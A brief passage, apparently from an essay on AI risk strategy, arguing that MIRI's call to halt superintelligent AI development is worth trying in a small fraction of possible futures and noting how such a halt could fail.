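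For this reason, MIRI's strategy is a better candidate for the rare branches than a second training method. Soares and Yudkowsky want people to stop building superintelligent AI, and a halt doesn't depend on today's alignment methods working. A halt could fail if a rival kept building in secret, or if people resumed before they knew how to do it safely. Someone who thinks MIRI's strategy is probably wrong could still want 1 branch in 1,000 to try it.
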